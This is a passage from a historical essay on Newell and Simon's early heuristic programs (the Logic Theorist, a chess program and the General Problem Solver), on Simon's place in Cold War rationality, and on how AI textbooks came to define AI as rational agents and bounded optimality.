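Newell was interested in the computer as a machine that could adapt. RAND moved him to Pittsburgh to work with Simon, and in December 1955 the two conceived the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic. The National Academies' memoir *Allen Newell* says that people usually regard the program as the birth of artificial intelligence. Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's family and students acted it out, with each person following the instructions on a card. Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, then got it working on the JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer in Santa Monica.

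The three men went on to write a chess program and the General Problem Solver. In each case there were far more possibilities than the JOHNNIAC could examine, so they had to decide which ones the program would ignore.

### The Logic Theorist

In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The book's first theorems concern "not", "or" and "if … then", and follow from five axioms. One way to prove a theorem is to write down everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on, until the theorem appears. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys with typewriters would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. The algorithm eventually finds a proof if one exists. But if each line led to ten new ones, the eighth step alone would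 produce 100 million lines for each axiom.

The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the theorem, using three methods. In the table, A → B means "if A, then B", which *Principia* defines as "not-A or B".

| Method | Theorem to prove | Already known | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | (p → not-p) → not-p | (p or p) → p | Nothing |
| Detachment | p or not-p | (p or q) → (q or p) | not-p or p |
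| Chaining | p → (p or q) | p → (q or p) | (q or p) → (p or q) |

*Substitution* means replacing the letters in a known theorem. Replacing p with not-p in the first example gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" can be written as p → not-p, which completes the proof.

*Detachment* uses the rule that if A and A → B are proved, so is B. The program looks for a known theorem whose right-hand side it can turn into the expression it is trying to prove, and the left-hand side becomes a new problem. Here, the known axiom can be rewritten as (not-p or p) → (p or not-p), so it is enough to prove "not-p or p".

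*Chaining* uses the fact that A → B and B → C together give A → C. The program can already get from p to "q or p", so it only has to get from there to "p or q". It can do this by exchanging the letters in the axiom from the detachment example.

The program tried substitution first. If that failed, it used detachment and chaining to create easier problems, tried substitution on each, and kept a list of those it had not solved. It stopped when it had a complete proof or ran out of time, memory or problems to try. To save work, it skipped known theorems that looked too different from the current problem, for instance in how many different letters they contained. This could make it skip a theorem it needed, so it was not guaranteed to find a proof even if one existed.

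In their RAND paper, *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), Newell and Simon contrasted this reliance on heuristics with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from *Principia* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. The program stopped at the first proof it found, so it was not searching for a better one.

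The program proved elementary theorems, so History of Information overstates its ability in saying it could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. These theorems were also a poor test of whether heuristics are necessary, because a theorem about "not", "or" and "if … then" with three letters can be checked by trying the eight combinations of true and false. The logician Hao Wang used a systematic method designed for such logic, and by 1960 his program had proved more than 200 of the theorems in *Principia* within minutes, which suggests that the British Museum algorithm had been a weak baseline for judging heuristics.

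Newell, Shaw and Simon could answer that they wanted to explain how people solve problems, and people don't use Wang's method. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they treated a program as a theory of behavior that predicts exactly what an observer should see a person do. They acknowledged that such a theory describes only one organism in one class of situations.

### An acceptance level in chess

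The standard plan for a chess program came from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who applied von Neumann's minimax rule to the game in 1950. Such a program searches a few moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the highest score if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

Newell, Shaw and Simon described a different design in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They gave the program a list of goals, such as keeping its pieces and controlling the center of the board, and each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves. The program then analyzed the proposed moves one at a time. One of their rules for the final choice was to set an acceptance level and play the first move that reached it. This implemented Simon's 1955 rule, including its reliance on the worst case, because a move's score depended on the opponent's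 best reply.

Suppose the acceptance level is 0, meaning that White comes out no worse than before, and that the first three moves on the list would score −1, 1 and 3. The program rejects the first, plays the second and never examines the third. It also saves work on the moves it rejects. If White has 30 moves and Black has 30 replies to each, a program that scores everything has to examine 900 positions. A program with an acceptance level can reject a move as soon as it finds one reply that takes the score below 0. If it finds such a reply to the first move on the fifth try, then checks all 30 replies to the second, it has examined 35 positions.

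A small change would turn this program into a maximizer. After finding a move that scores 1, it would raise its acceptance level to 1 and keep searching, accepting only a move that scores higher. It could still reject a move as soon as it found one good enough reply for the opponent, but by the end of the list it would have found the best move. This is part of the idea behind alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as a full minimax search while skipping lines that cannot affect it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with inventing alpha-beta, which several others also invented independently. The satisficing and maximizing programs can use the same scores and shortcuts, but the maximizer raises its acceptance level after a move reaches it and the satisficer does not.

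### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's search methods were tied to logic. Newell and Simon wanted to separate the two, and by December 1958 they had written their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. For example, a father who wants to get his son to school notices that the difference is distance. A car would reduce it, but the car won't start, so getting a new battery becomes his new goal.

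The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a record of GPS solving a small puzzle in logic. It has to turn the first of these expressions into the second:

R and (not-P → Q)

(Q or P) and R

Its rules allow it to swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and to replace A → B with "not-A or B". Another rule turns an "and" into an "or", or the reverse, by adding the right negations. GPS proceeds as follows:

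1. The two main parts are in the wrong order, so it swaps them and gets (not-P → Q) and R.
2. The left-hand part now has an arrow where the goal has "or". GPS considers the rule that exchanges "and" for "or", but it would have to remove the arrow before using it. It rejects this as no easier than the problem it already has.
3. It tries the rule for replacing arrows and gets (P or Q) and R.
4. P and Q are in the wrong order, so it swaps them and gets (Q or P) and R.
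5. It compares the result with the goal, finds that they are identical, and stops.

GPS was general in that the same procedure could work on different subjects, but a person had to supply the rules for each subject, the kinds of difference to look for, and the rules likely to reduce them. In this puzzle, much of the intelligence lies in knowing that the order of the parts and the connective between them are the differences that matter. Means-ends analysis can also fail when the only solution begins with a step that makes things look worse. For example, a driver who refuses to go north because the city is to the south will never reach a highway entrance a mile to the north.

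### Goals as tests and goals as quantities

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) gave a general definition of a problem. Stating a problem means giving a test that solutions must pass and a way of generating candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes. On this definition, the Logic Theorist's goal is a proof of the theorem, and GPS's goal in the puzzle is an expression identical to the second one. Each state that the program reaches either passes or fails the test.

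The planners in the engine depot had a different kind of goal, which was to make the value of the overhauled engines as large as possible. If they found a plan worth 90, they could not tell from that value alone whether they had finished. They also had to know that no plan was worth more than 100.

The same difference would arise in logic if the goal were the *shortest* proof. After finding a proof of eight lines, the program would still have to rule out every shorter one, which would bring back much of the exhaustive search that the Logic Theorist avoided. A test requires less search because the program can stop at the first proof that passes, but a clumsy proof of fifty lines passes as well as an elegant one of five. If length matters, the programmer has to include a limit on it in the test.

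A program can use quantities without having a quantity as its goal. GPS tries to reduce the differences between expressions, which could be counted, but its goal is met once the expressions are identical. The chess program scores every move, and a move passes if its score reaches the acceptance level. Checkmate, the goal of the whole game, is also either achieved or not, and the program uses scores as a guide because it cannot see that far ahead.

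Any test can be written as a quantity that is 1 if a state passes and 0 if it fails. For the Logic Theorist, the difference between passing a test and maximizing that quantity is only a matter of notation, because the program can check every line of a proof and a maximizer would stop at the same point. The difference affects behavior when the machine can't be certain that a state passes. Suppose a machine has to fill a box with 100 screws and its counter is slightly unreliable. If its goal is for the counter to read 100, it counts once and stops. But if its goal is to make the probability of 100 screws as high as possible, it has a reason to keep counting, because each recount would help a little. Writing the goal as 1 or 0 therefore keeps it a test only if the machine also has a standard for how sure it must be. Newell, Shaw and Simon rarely faced this difficulty, because in logic the program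 had all the relevant information and nothing changed unless it acted.

### Beyond operations research

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958), divides problems into two kinds. A problem is well structured if one can describe it in numbers, state the goal as a quantity to maximize or minimize, and solve it with a known method of computation, such as linear programming. But many of the most important decisions managers make are ill structured, and operations research could offer little help with them except advice to rely on judgment. Simon and Newell claimed that heuristic programs would let computers tackle these problems. They predicted that in the "visible future" computers would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their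 minds.

The claim went well beyond their evidence. Chess and the logic of *Principia* have exact rules and a clear test of success, so they are ill structured only because they lack a practical method of computation. A manager deciding what her company should make next year also lacks a list of permitted moves and a test of whether she has succeeded. The heuristics of 1957 reduced the search in problems already stated precisely, but did not help with stating a problem in the first place.

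Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

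Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, responded with a sarcastic letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He wrote that anyone who wanted to be honored as a prophet in his own time should follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that psychologists also attacked the speech. A chess programmer quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki remembered laughing at the chess prediction, because he saw nothing in the RAND program like the play needed even at master level. He added that the program had never played in a tournament.

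He was right about the date. AGIRecord, a website that tracks predictions about AI, puts the best chess programs of 1968 well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. The theorem also took about forty years, on a reasonable reading. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The music prediction is hard to score because the result depends on which critics one asks. The psychology prediction did best. Most theories did not become programs, but by the late 1960s many psychologists were describing thought as information processing, which is fairly close to the second half of the prediction.

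Deep Blue, which fulfilled the chess prediction late, was much closer to Shannon's plan than to a program that looks at a few sensible moves and takes the first acceptable one. It examined about 200 million positions a second and played the move with the highest score. It also used heuristics, because it could not search to the end of the game and had to estimate how good a position was. Once computers were fast enough, maximizing an approximate score worked better in chess than satisficing did. One would expect this if satisficing is a response to scarce computing power, but the result doesn't show which approach works better in problems where nobody can write down a good score.

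### How far the programs embodied bounded rationality

The historian Lorraine Daston places the Logic Theorist within the history of bounded rationality. Her *Simon and the Sirens* (2015) characterizes bounded rationality as a search for the most efficient means to a given end, though not necessarily the best, whether the end is curing patients or proving theorems. Simon thought his idea applied to machines, since his Nobel lecture refers to "the limited computational powers of men and computers". But "most efficient" is a stricter standard than Simon's. He had written in 1955 that an organism's shortcuts might not be the best ones even for the effort available to it, and Wang's program showed that this was true of the Logic Theorist's shortcuts.

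Daston was commenting on essays that included Stephanie Dick's *Of Models and Machines* (2015), a history of how Simon and his colleagues turned a model of human reasoning into a working program. Dick argues that this meant dealing with limits that no human logician has. The JOHNNIAC had a small memory, and nobody could predict how long the program's lists of theorems and problems would become. The team therefore stored each item together with the address of the next, so that a list could grow wherever there was room. People don't prove theorems that way, and Dick concludes that it is harder than Simon supposed to separate a mind's internal limits from the tools and materials it works with.

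The link to satisficing is even looser. The Logic Theorist took the first proof it found, as the British Museum algorithm would have done, but the two differed in which lines they explored. A program can use heuristics to look for the best option, as Deep Blue did, or satisfice without them by checking options in order and taking the first acceptable one. The Logic Theorist also had no aspiration level that could fall, because a partial proof would not have been acceptable. Of the early programs, only the chess program had a standard that its designers could set higher or lower.

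Some of the heuristics came from outside Simon's theory of choice. Newell had studied at Stanford with the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) advised students to work backward from what they wanted to prove. Newell had also written a paper on an adaptive chess program before he began collaborating with Simon. In the 1980s Newell proposed describing an agent at the "knowledge level", by its goals and what it knows. Such a description leaves out search, the subject of all three programs.

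## Whether Simon was a dissenter or an architect of Cold War rationality

Simon is hard to classify as either a dissenter or an architect because he spent much of the 1950s arguing against economists' model of the decision-maker as an optimizer, while the Air Force, the Navy and the Ford Foundation helped fund his research. The University of Chicago Press's summary of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* lists him first among the people behind Cold War rationality, but the book itself contrasts his program with the economists' optimizing.

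Whether Simon was an outsider or an insider matters to the later history of the optimizing agent. If he was an outsider, that model had little competition in the American institutions where researchers were developing formal theories of choice. If he was an insider, those institutions had also produced a rival model that later writers on AI could have taken up.

### A critic from the start

Simon doubted that people choose with complete knowledge before he worked on military contracts. Daston finds the idea of bounded rationality already present in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), and in 1991 Simon wrote that he would not object if people described his whole scientific output as largely a gloss on that book. The Air Force's first grant to Carnegie came in 1949, so the idea can't have come from military funding. The funding may well have influenced the form the idea took, since Simon explained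 it in words in 1947 but mathematically in his 1953 paper for RAND.

Simon quarrelled with economists for decades. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, reviews a series of these quarrels and remarks that they "explored the limits of academic insult". Simon even disagreed with his colleagues at the Cowles Commission about what mathematics was for. He considered it a "language of discovery", while Koopmans and others treated it as a "language of proof". Spender concludes that mainstream economists and theorists of public administration have largely ignored Simon, and that his reputation is now greatest among scholars of business and computing.

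However, disagreeing with the Cold War rationalists did not by itself make someone an outsider. According to *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, they constantly criticized one another and never formed a school. For example, Thomas Schelling, one of the book's central figures, doubted that games in which one side's gain is the other's loss were much use for modeling strategy.

### Building institutions

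The case for calling Simon an architect begins with the organizations he helped to build. In 1950 he, William Cooper and a colleague named Rosenblatt wrote a plan for the research that Project SCOOP was funding at Carnegie. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute* quotes the plan's aims, which included working out how to link a single firm's planning to the economy and to wartime planning. Cooper promised the Air Force that the group would simplify its methods until practicing administrators could use them, the point the group called the "handbook stage".

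Cooper became the first president of the Institute of Management Sciences in 1953. Simon was one of its national officers in its early years and joined the editorial board of its journal, *Management Science*. In *Herbert A. Simon: The Bounds of Reason in Modern America* (2005), the historian Hunter Crowther-Heyck writes that Simon played a leading part in making Carnegie's business school a model for new schools across the country. In Crowther-Heyck's account, Simon used grant proposals, hiring and firing to assemble teams that combined practical projects with basic research and shared mathematics as a common language.

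Simon did something similar for psychology. In the summer of 1958 he and Newell ran a three-week institute at RAND to introduce social scientists to simulating thought on computers. SSRC's *Simulating Cognition* lists the psychologist George Miller and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky among their assistants. Whatever his position among economists, Simon was clearly an insider in management science and in the new computer-based psychology.

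### The 1958 claim for formal rules

That same year Simon, Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Melvin Anshen presented Carnegie's production-planning methods in the *Harvard Business Review*. They called their mathematical approach "more rational than judgment based on experience and informed hunch". Klein reports that they argued it was more precise and consistent, and that it translated decisions "from a language that permits the implicit to a language that compels the explicit."

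Suppose a manager tells his foreman to build up some stock before the spring, but not too much. To use a formal rule, he has to say how many barrels he wants and what a shortage would cost. Other people can then check and dispute his figures, and the same figures will always lead to the same decision.

These are real advantages, but they don't make a decision good. A factory that made exactly 100 barrels every month would be precise and consistent, but it might still run out of paint every spring. The team's better evidence was its estimate of what the paint factory would have saved, but that estimate was hypothetical. The article also had five authors, so Simon may not have written the sentence himself.

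But Simon did put his name to it, a year after introducing the term "bounded rationality". The two are compatible. If a manager cannot weigh the costs of 1,500 items in his head, that is a reason to give him a formula that takes five minutes. Simon could therefore use the limits of the human mind to argue both against the economists' picture of business and for management science.

In an earlier memorandum to the Navy, written in 1954, Simon and Holt gave more credit to ordinary practice. They said that they had avoided "drawing any sharp line" between theory and rule of thumb, and that good theories could help the people who ran a factory. But a rule of thumb can still be stated, and Simon did not, in either text, defend managers who decide well but cannot explain how.

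### What the patrons changed

Several historians have asked whether Simon's patrons influenced his ideas. In *Machine Dreams* (2002), Philip Mirowski counts him among the "cyborg" scientists, who studied people and machines as parts of one system. Mirowski also discusses Simon's Air Force-funded work at Cowles, which he did while the Air Force was also paying for research at Carnegie. *Cybernetics and the machinery of rationality* reviews Mirowski's book, Crowther-Heyck's biography of Simon, and a biography of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

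In *Herbert A. Simon as a cyborg scientist*, Esther-Mirjam Sent connects Simon's move from decision making to problem solving with a change in who funded his work, and notes that his new science needed large sums of money and got them. The timing suggests a connection, but either change could have caused the other. A researcher who had decided to write programs had to find someone who owned a computer, and in the early 1950s that was often someone with a military budget.

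Mie Augier has focused instead on the Ford Foundation's support for Simon's behavioral science. According to Klein, Augier emphasizes a single thread running through Simon's career, while Crowther-Heyck and Sent emphasize his changes of field. But Sent also argues, in *Sent simulating Simon simulating scientists*, that a search for complex, hierarchical systems connected all his fields.

The Carnegie records also show that the same Navy contract supported work on both bounded rationality and rational expectations, which suggests that patrons were not simply funding a particular theory of choice. The military did insist on a usable procedure. Its mathematicians had to do more than prove that an optimal plan existed, because an officer or clerk had to be able to compute one. Klein argues that this demand produced a mathematical idea of rationality tied to what people could calculate.

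Foka-Kavalieraki places Simon in the government-funded, axiomatic tradition despite his criticism of economic man. Simon's work was government-funded, but the axiomatic label does not fit, since his 1955 model has no axioms of preference. Foka-Kavalieraki also thinks Simon's Chicago degree made it harder for Cold War circles to accept him, and quotes his recollection that any Chicago graduate faced a full investigation before getting a security clearance. If so, the difficulty did not last long, because Simon was consulting for RAND by the early 1950s.

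### Rules without an optimum

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the belief that the rational choice is the best one available from the belief that people can write down explicit rules for choosing rationally. A person can hold either belief without the other, as this rough table shows.

| | The rational choice is the best one | It need not be the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules can capture it | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Simon |
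| It may depend on skill or judgment that nobody can state | Friedman | Frank Knight |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a solution to a game to be a "complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations". Friedman's billiard player makes the best shot without knowing any formula. Knight headed Chicago's economics department when Simon arrived as a student in 1933. According to Spender, Knight thought that part of economic life lay beyond rigorous science, and that people had to use judgment where the facts did not settle a question. On this reading, Simon rejected optimization as the definition of rationality but believed that a rational mind computes by rules.

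Simon's complaint about economists supports this. According to Sent, he felt that he was serious about the formal foundations of rationality and that neoclassical economists were not. Someone who distrusted formal rules would have complained that economists took them too seriously.

Simon's view of intuition fits too. He described good intuition as analysis "frozen into habit", which made an experienced manager's hunch the product of a procedure, even if the manager could not say what the procedure was. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg traces the beginning of his doubts about Simon's view to his review of one of Simon's books on management, Mintzberg (1977), *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*, which predates that description.

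The most ambitious example is his work on scientific discovery. In 1981 Simon, Patrick Langley and Gary Bradshaw described BACON.4, one of a series of programs that looked for laws in tables of data. Two of their heuristics were to try the ratio of two quantities that rise together, and the product of two quantities when one falls as the other rises. If the result is constant, the program has found a law. The table shows these rules applied to three planets, where D is a planet's distance from the sun and P is the length of its year, both relative to the earth's.

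| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The program follows explicit rules throughout, but it stops when it finds a constant and never looks for the best possible law.

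Daston objects that BACON.4 assumes what it is supposed to discover, because someone had already picked out distance and period as the quantities to compare and had cleaned the data. BACON.4 also leaves out the long, erratic route Kepler took to his results, which he described in his letters and in a book. Simon and his colleagues themselves did not claim that the program had discovered the underlying atomic theory when it worked out the chemical composition of water, and they admitted that it was "not easy to specify what is missing".

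Daston's criticism is strong, but it is about whether BACON.4 explains discovery. The program is still very clear evidence of what Simon believed. In 1992 he wrote that programs already designed strategies, learned language and made scientific discoveries in "humanoid ways", in a passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein use as the epigraph to *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

### Evidence that fits less well

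Simon was willing to compute an optimum when the problem was small enough, as he did for the paint factory. But he objected to making the optimum the test of whether a person had chosen rationally.

His heuristics also fit awkwardly with the kind of rule that *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* treats as the model for Cold War rationality. The book uses the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov's definition of an algorithm, which requires that the instructions leave nothing to choice, work for a range of starting data, and reach the desired result whenever the data are suitable. The Logic Theorist met the first two conditions but not the third, since it could stop without finding a proof that existed. One could reply that the program as a whole was still mechanical, because it always stopped and reported either a proof or a failure. Simon kept the mechanical procedure but gave up the guarantee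 of success, which would have been much of the attraction for generals who hoped that rules would bring certainty to nuclear strategy.

Simon's belief in rules also predates the Cold War. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Science*, he already thought of the mind as a kind of logic machine, working from premises to conclusions, before he compared it with a computer. Spender traces part of his outlook to the 1930s, when he learned logical positivism from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap at Chicago. Spender also quotes Simon's view that reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied the premises, including the values it should serve. Simon therefore never thought that a procedure could determine what a city's playgrounds were for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took preferences as given, so this view does not separate him from the other Cold War rationalists.

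Daston's broader criticism is that bounded rationality treats deliberation as a luxury and leaves little room for it. Deliberation was central to Simon's procedural rationality, but he meant an orderly search by someone with limited time, whereas Daston means insight and an understanding of causes. She and Klein both helped write *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, so their agreement that Simon belongs in its story is not independent confirmation.

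The word "rule" also refers to two quite different things in Simon's work. In his studies of chess players, the rules were a hypothesis about what a good player already does, and a psychologist could accept them without wanting to replace the player. In the paint factory, the rules were instructions that a clerk could follow in place of the manager's judgment. Cold War rationality, understood as a set of rules that replace judgment, therefore fits Simon's management science much better than his psychology.

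## How AI textbooks came to define AI as building rational agents

The AI textbooks of the 1970s and early 1980s taught a field that Newell and Simon had done much to shape. Nils Nilsson's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) covered search, proofs in logic, planning, and programs built from if-then rules. Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and Elaine Rich's book of the same name (1983) gave more space to representing knowledge. All three taught that an intelligent program searches for a solution and uses knowledge to keep the search short.

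In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which they organized around the rational agent. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a *rational* agent acts to maximize its expected performance given what it knows. By the time the fourth edition appeared in 2021, more than 1,400 schools had used the book.

### Two kinds of definition

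The older books did teach some optimizing. Nilsson had helped to invent A*, a search method that finds the shortest path to a goal if it never overestimates the remaining distance. But the books treated optimality as a property of certain algorithms, not as part of the definition of AI. In a 1991 edition, Rich and Kevin Knight defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. That definition excludes tasks that computers already do better, such as chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

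In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig sorted eight textbook definitions of AI by whether they concerned thought or behavior, and whether they measured success against people or against an ideal. They put their own approach with the definitions about acting rationally. The two definitions they quoted in that group describe AI as the design of "intelligent agents" and as concerned with "intelligent behavior in artifacts" (the second is from Nilsson, 1998). Neither mentions maximizing anything, so that part of Russell and Norvig's definition did not come from these two books.

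Russell and Norvig gave two reasons for defining AI as building rational agents. First, rationality is broader than correct logical inference, since pulling a hand off a hot stove is rational but involves no inference. Second, rationality is easier to study scientifically than human behavior, because its standard is clear and applies in any environment, whereas human behavior evolved for one environment and is far from perfect. They compared AI to aeronautics, where engineers succeeded after they stopped imitating birds.

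These are good reasons not to copy people, but a clear standard doesn't have to be an optimum. For example, "prove this theorem within an hour" is a clear standard. Russell and Norvig also classified the General Problem Solver as "thinking humanly", because Newell and Simon had compared its steps with those of human subjects, and they left research of that kind to cognitive science.

### Newell's principle of rationality

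Newell had put the agent at the center of AI fifteen years earlier, in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In that address, *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), also published as a journal article in 1982, he proposed describing a system by its goals and knowledge, without saying how it computes. His "principle of rationality" then predicts the system's behavior: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People use something like this principle when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come.

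Newell pointed out that the principle "does not have built into it any notion of optimal or best". Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon and knows that routes A, B and C will all get her there in time. The principle selects all three without ranking them. If she also wants to avoid tolls, and only B and D are toll-free, a further principle selects B, the only route that meets both goals. She does not have to decide how many minutes a dollar is worth, just as Simon's job seeker did not have to put a price on the climate.

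The difficulty comes when no route meets both goals, or when she can't be sure how long any of them will take. Newell suggested adding preferences between goals for the first case, and expected values or minimax for the second. He recognized that game theorists and decision theorists had already tried this, but he denied that it led to a principle that would always determine the action. Newell thought that giving an agent complete preferences over every situation abandoned the project of explaining its choices by what it wants and knows, because the preferences then specify the choices directly.

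His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?" In it, a princess knows that a tiger waits behind one door and a beautiful rival behind the other, and she has to signal to her lover which to open. We could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of her knowledge and goals.

Newell presented all this as a refinement of an existing view of adaptive systems, which he traced through Simon's work back to the 1940s. An AI textbook could therefore have made the rational agent its central idea without defining that agent as an optimizer.

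### Uncertainty and conflicting goals

The gaps Newell left caused practical trouble for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for blood infections, attached a "certainty factor" to its conclusions. If two pieces of evidence each supported a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84. This formula is reasonable if the two pieces are independent, but it counts the same evidence twice if both come from a single laboratory culture.

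Chaining uncertain rules can also produce wrong conclusions. Suppose a program has the rules "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it probably rained". Given that the sprinkler was on, the program concludes that it probably rained. But the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so rain should become less likely.

Probability theory handles both cases correctly, and Peter Cheeseman argued for using it in "In Defense of Probability" (1985). The objection was the amount of information it required. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, each of which needs a probability. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) showed how to use far fewer probabilities with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of which variables depend directly on which others. If each of the thirty depends directly on at most three others,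 240 probabilities are enough.

Probabilities alone don't determine which action is best. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous infection. Giving an antibiotic to a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, leaving an infected patient untreated does 20, and the other two outcomes do none. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the doctor treats the patient and 0.1 × 20 = 2 if she waits, so she should treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. At a 4 percent chance of infection, she should wait. A rule such as "if the patient has an infection, give the antibiotic" leaves out how much harm each mistake would do, which the doctor needs to know to make this choice.

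Eric Horvitz and others therefore proposed expert systems that would follow decision theory instead of imitating how an expert thinks. The computer scientist Jon Doyle went further, suggesting in 1983 that AI itself be defined as the computational study of rational behavior. By 1992 he was calling economic rationality the "proper framework" for the question of how one should think, though he acknowledged Simon's objection that the theory requires too much information and computation to use directly.

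The technical case for using probabilities and measuring how much is at stake is strong, but the case for maximizing is weaker. The doctor could calculate the expected harm of each treatment in turn and accept the first that fell below a fixed limit, which is one of the rules in Simon's 1953 paper. That would be perverse with only two options and both numbers already in front of her, because choosing the better one takes no extra work, but it might be sensible with thousands of combinations of drugs and doses. Decision theory gave AI researchers probabilities, utilities and maximization together, but the failures of rule-based systems were mainly evidence for the first two.

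### Four standards of rationality

Russell himself did not expect machines to meet the usual standard. According to Furcy (1999), who summarized a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Eric Wefald had proposed in 1991 to redefine AI as the design of agents that act optimally within their limited computing resources. In the year the textbook appeared, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards:

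- *Perfect rationality*: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. Since computation takes time, no real agent can do this outside trivial environments.
- *Calculative rationality*: the agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been best when it started to think. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move.
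- *Metalevel rationality*: the agent chooses the best calculations to make as well as the best action. This is Good's Type II rationality, and choosing the calculations takes time too.
- *Bounded optimality*: the agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment.

They defined bounded optimality as follows:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments it might face. V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs program l, with each environment weighted by its probability. "Argmax" means the program that makes V largest.

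Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that reads zip codes and has to sort each letter into a bin before the next arrives. Suppose it can run either a fast program that takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5 or a careful one that takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. A program that doesn't finish in time scores 0.

| Time until the next letter | Fast program | Careful program |
|---|---|---|
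| Always 6 seconds | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 seconds, all equally likely | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| The same, on a machine twice as fast | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The careful program always gives the better answer if it finishes, but the bounded-optimal program depends on the timing of the letters and the speed of the machine. The designer has already chosen the program, so the machine does not have to work this out.

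A machine with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. The standard can therefore always be met, unlike perfect rationality. But the designer still has to find the program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian joked that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best one for chess. Their proofs cover much simpler machines, which choose among decision procedures whose speed and quality are already known. Simon's complaint about the traveling salesman problem, that it makes no sense to prescribe a solution nobody can find, applies here to the designer.

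They also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine. Many programs can be "good enough" by this standard without being the best, though the standard is still defined by comparison with the optimum.

Bounded optimality is also close to an idea Simon hinted at in 1953 but never worked out, that an organism optimizes within its own limits. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program solves the optimization problem defined by its machine and its environment.

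Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper differs somewhat from the textbook. In their second edition, Russell and Norvig admitted that perfect rationality was infeasible in complicated environments but adopted it as a good starting point for analysis. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proof, that programs designed to be calculatively rational might be poor starting points for building bounded-optimal ones. The two views are compatible, since a standard that helps in analyzing a problem may be a bad plan for a program. The textbook based its definition of a rational agent on the simpler standard, perfect rationality, but Russell has continued to favor bounded optimality. In a 2016 update of an earlier paper, he argued that it is closer to our informal idea of intelligence and narrows the gap between theory and practice.

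### What Russell and Norvig say about satisficing

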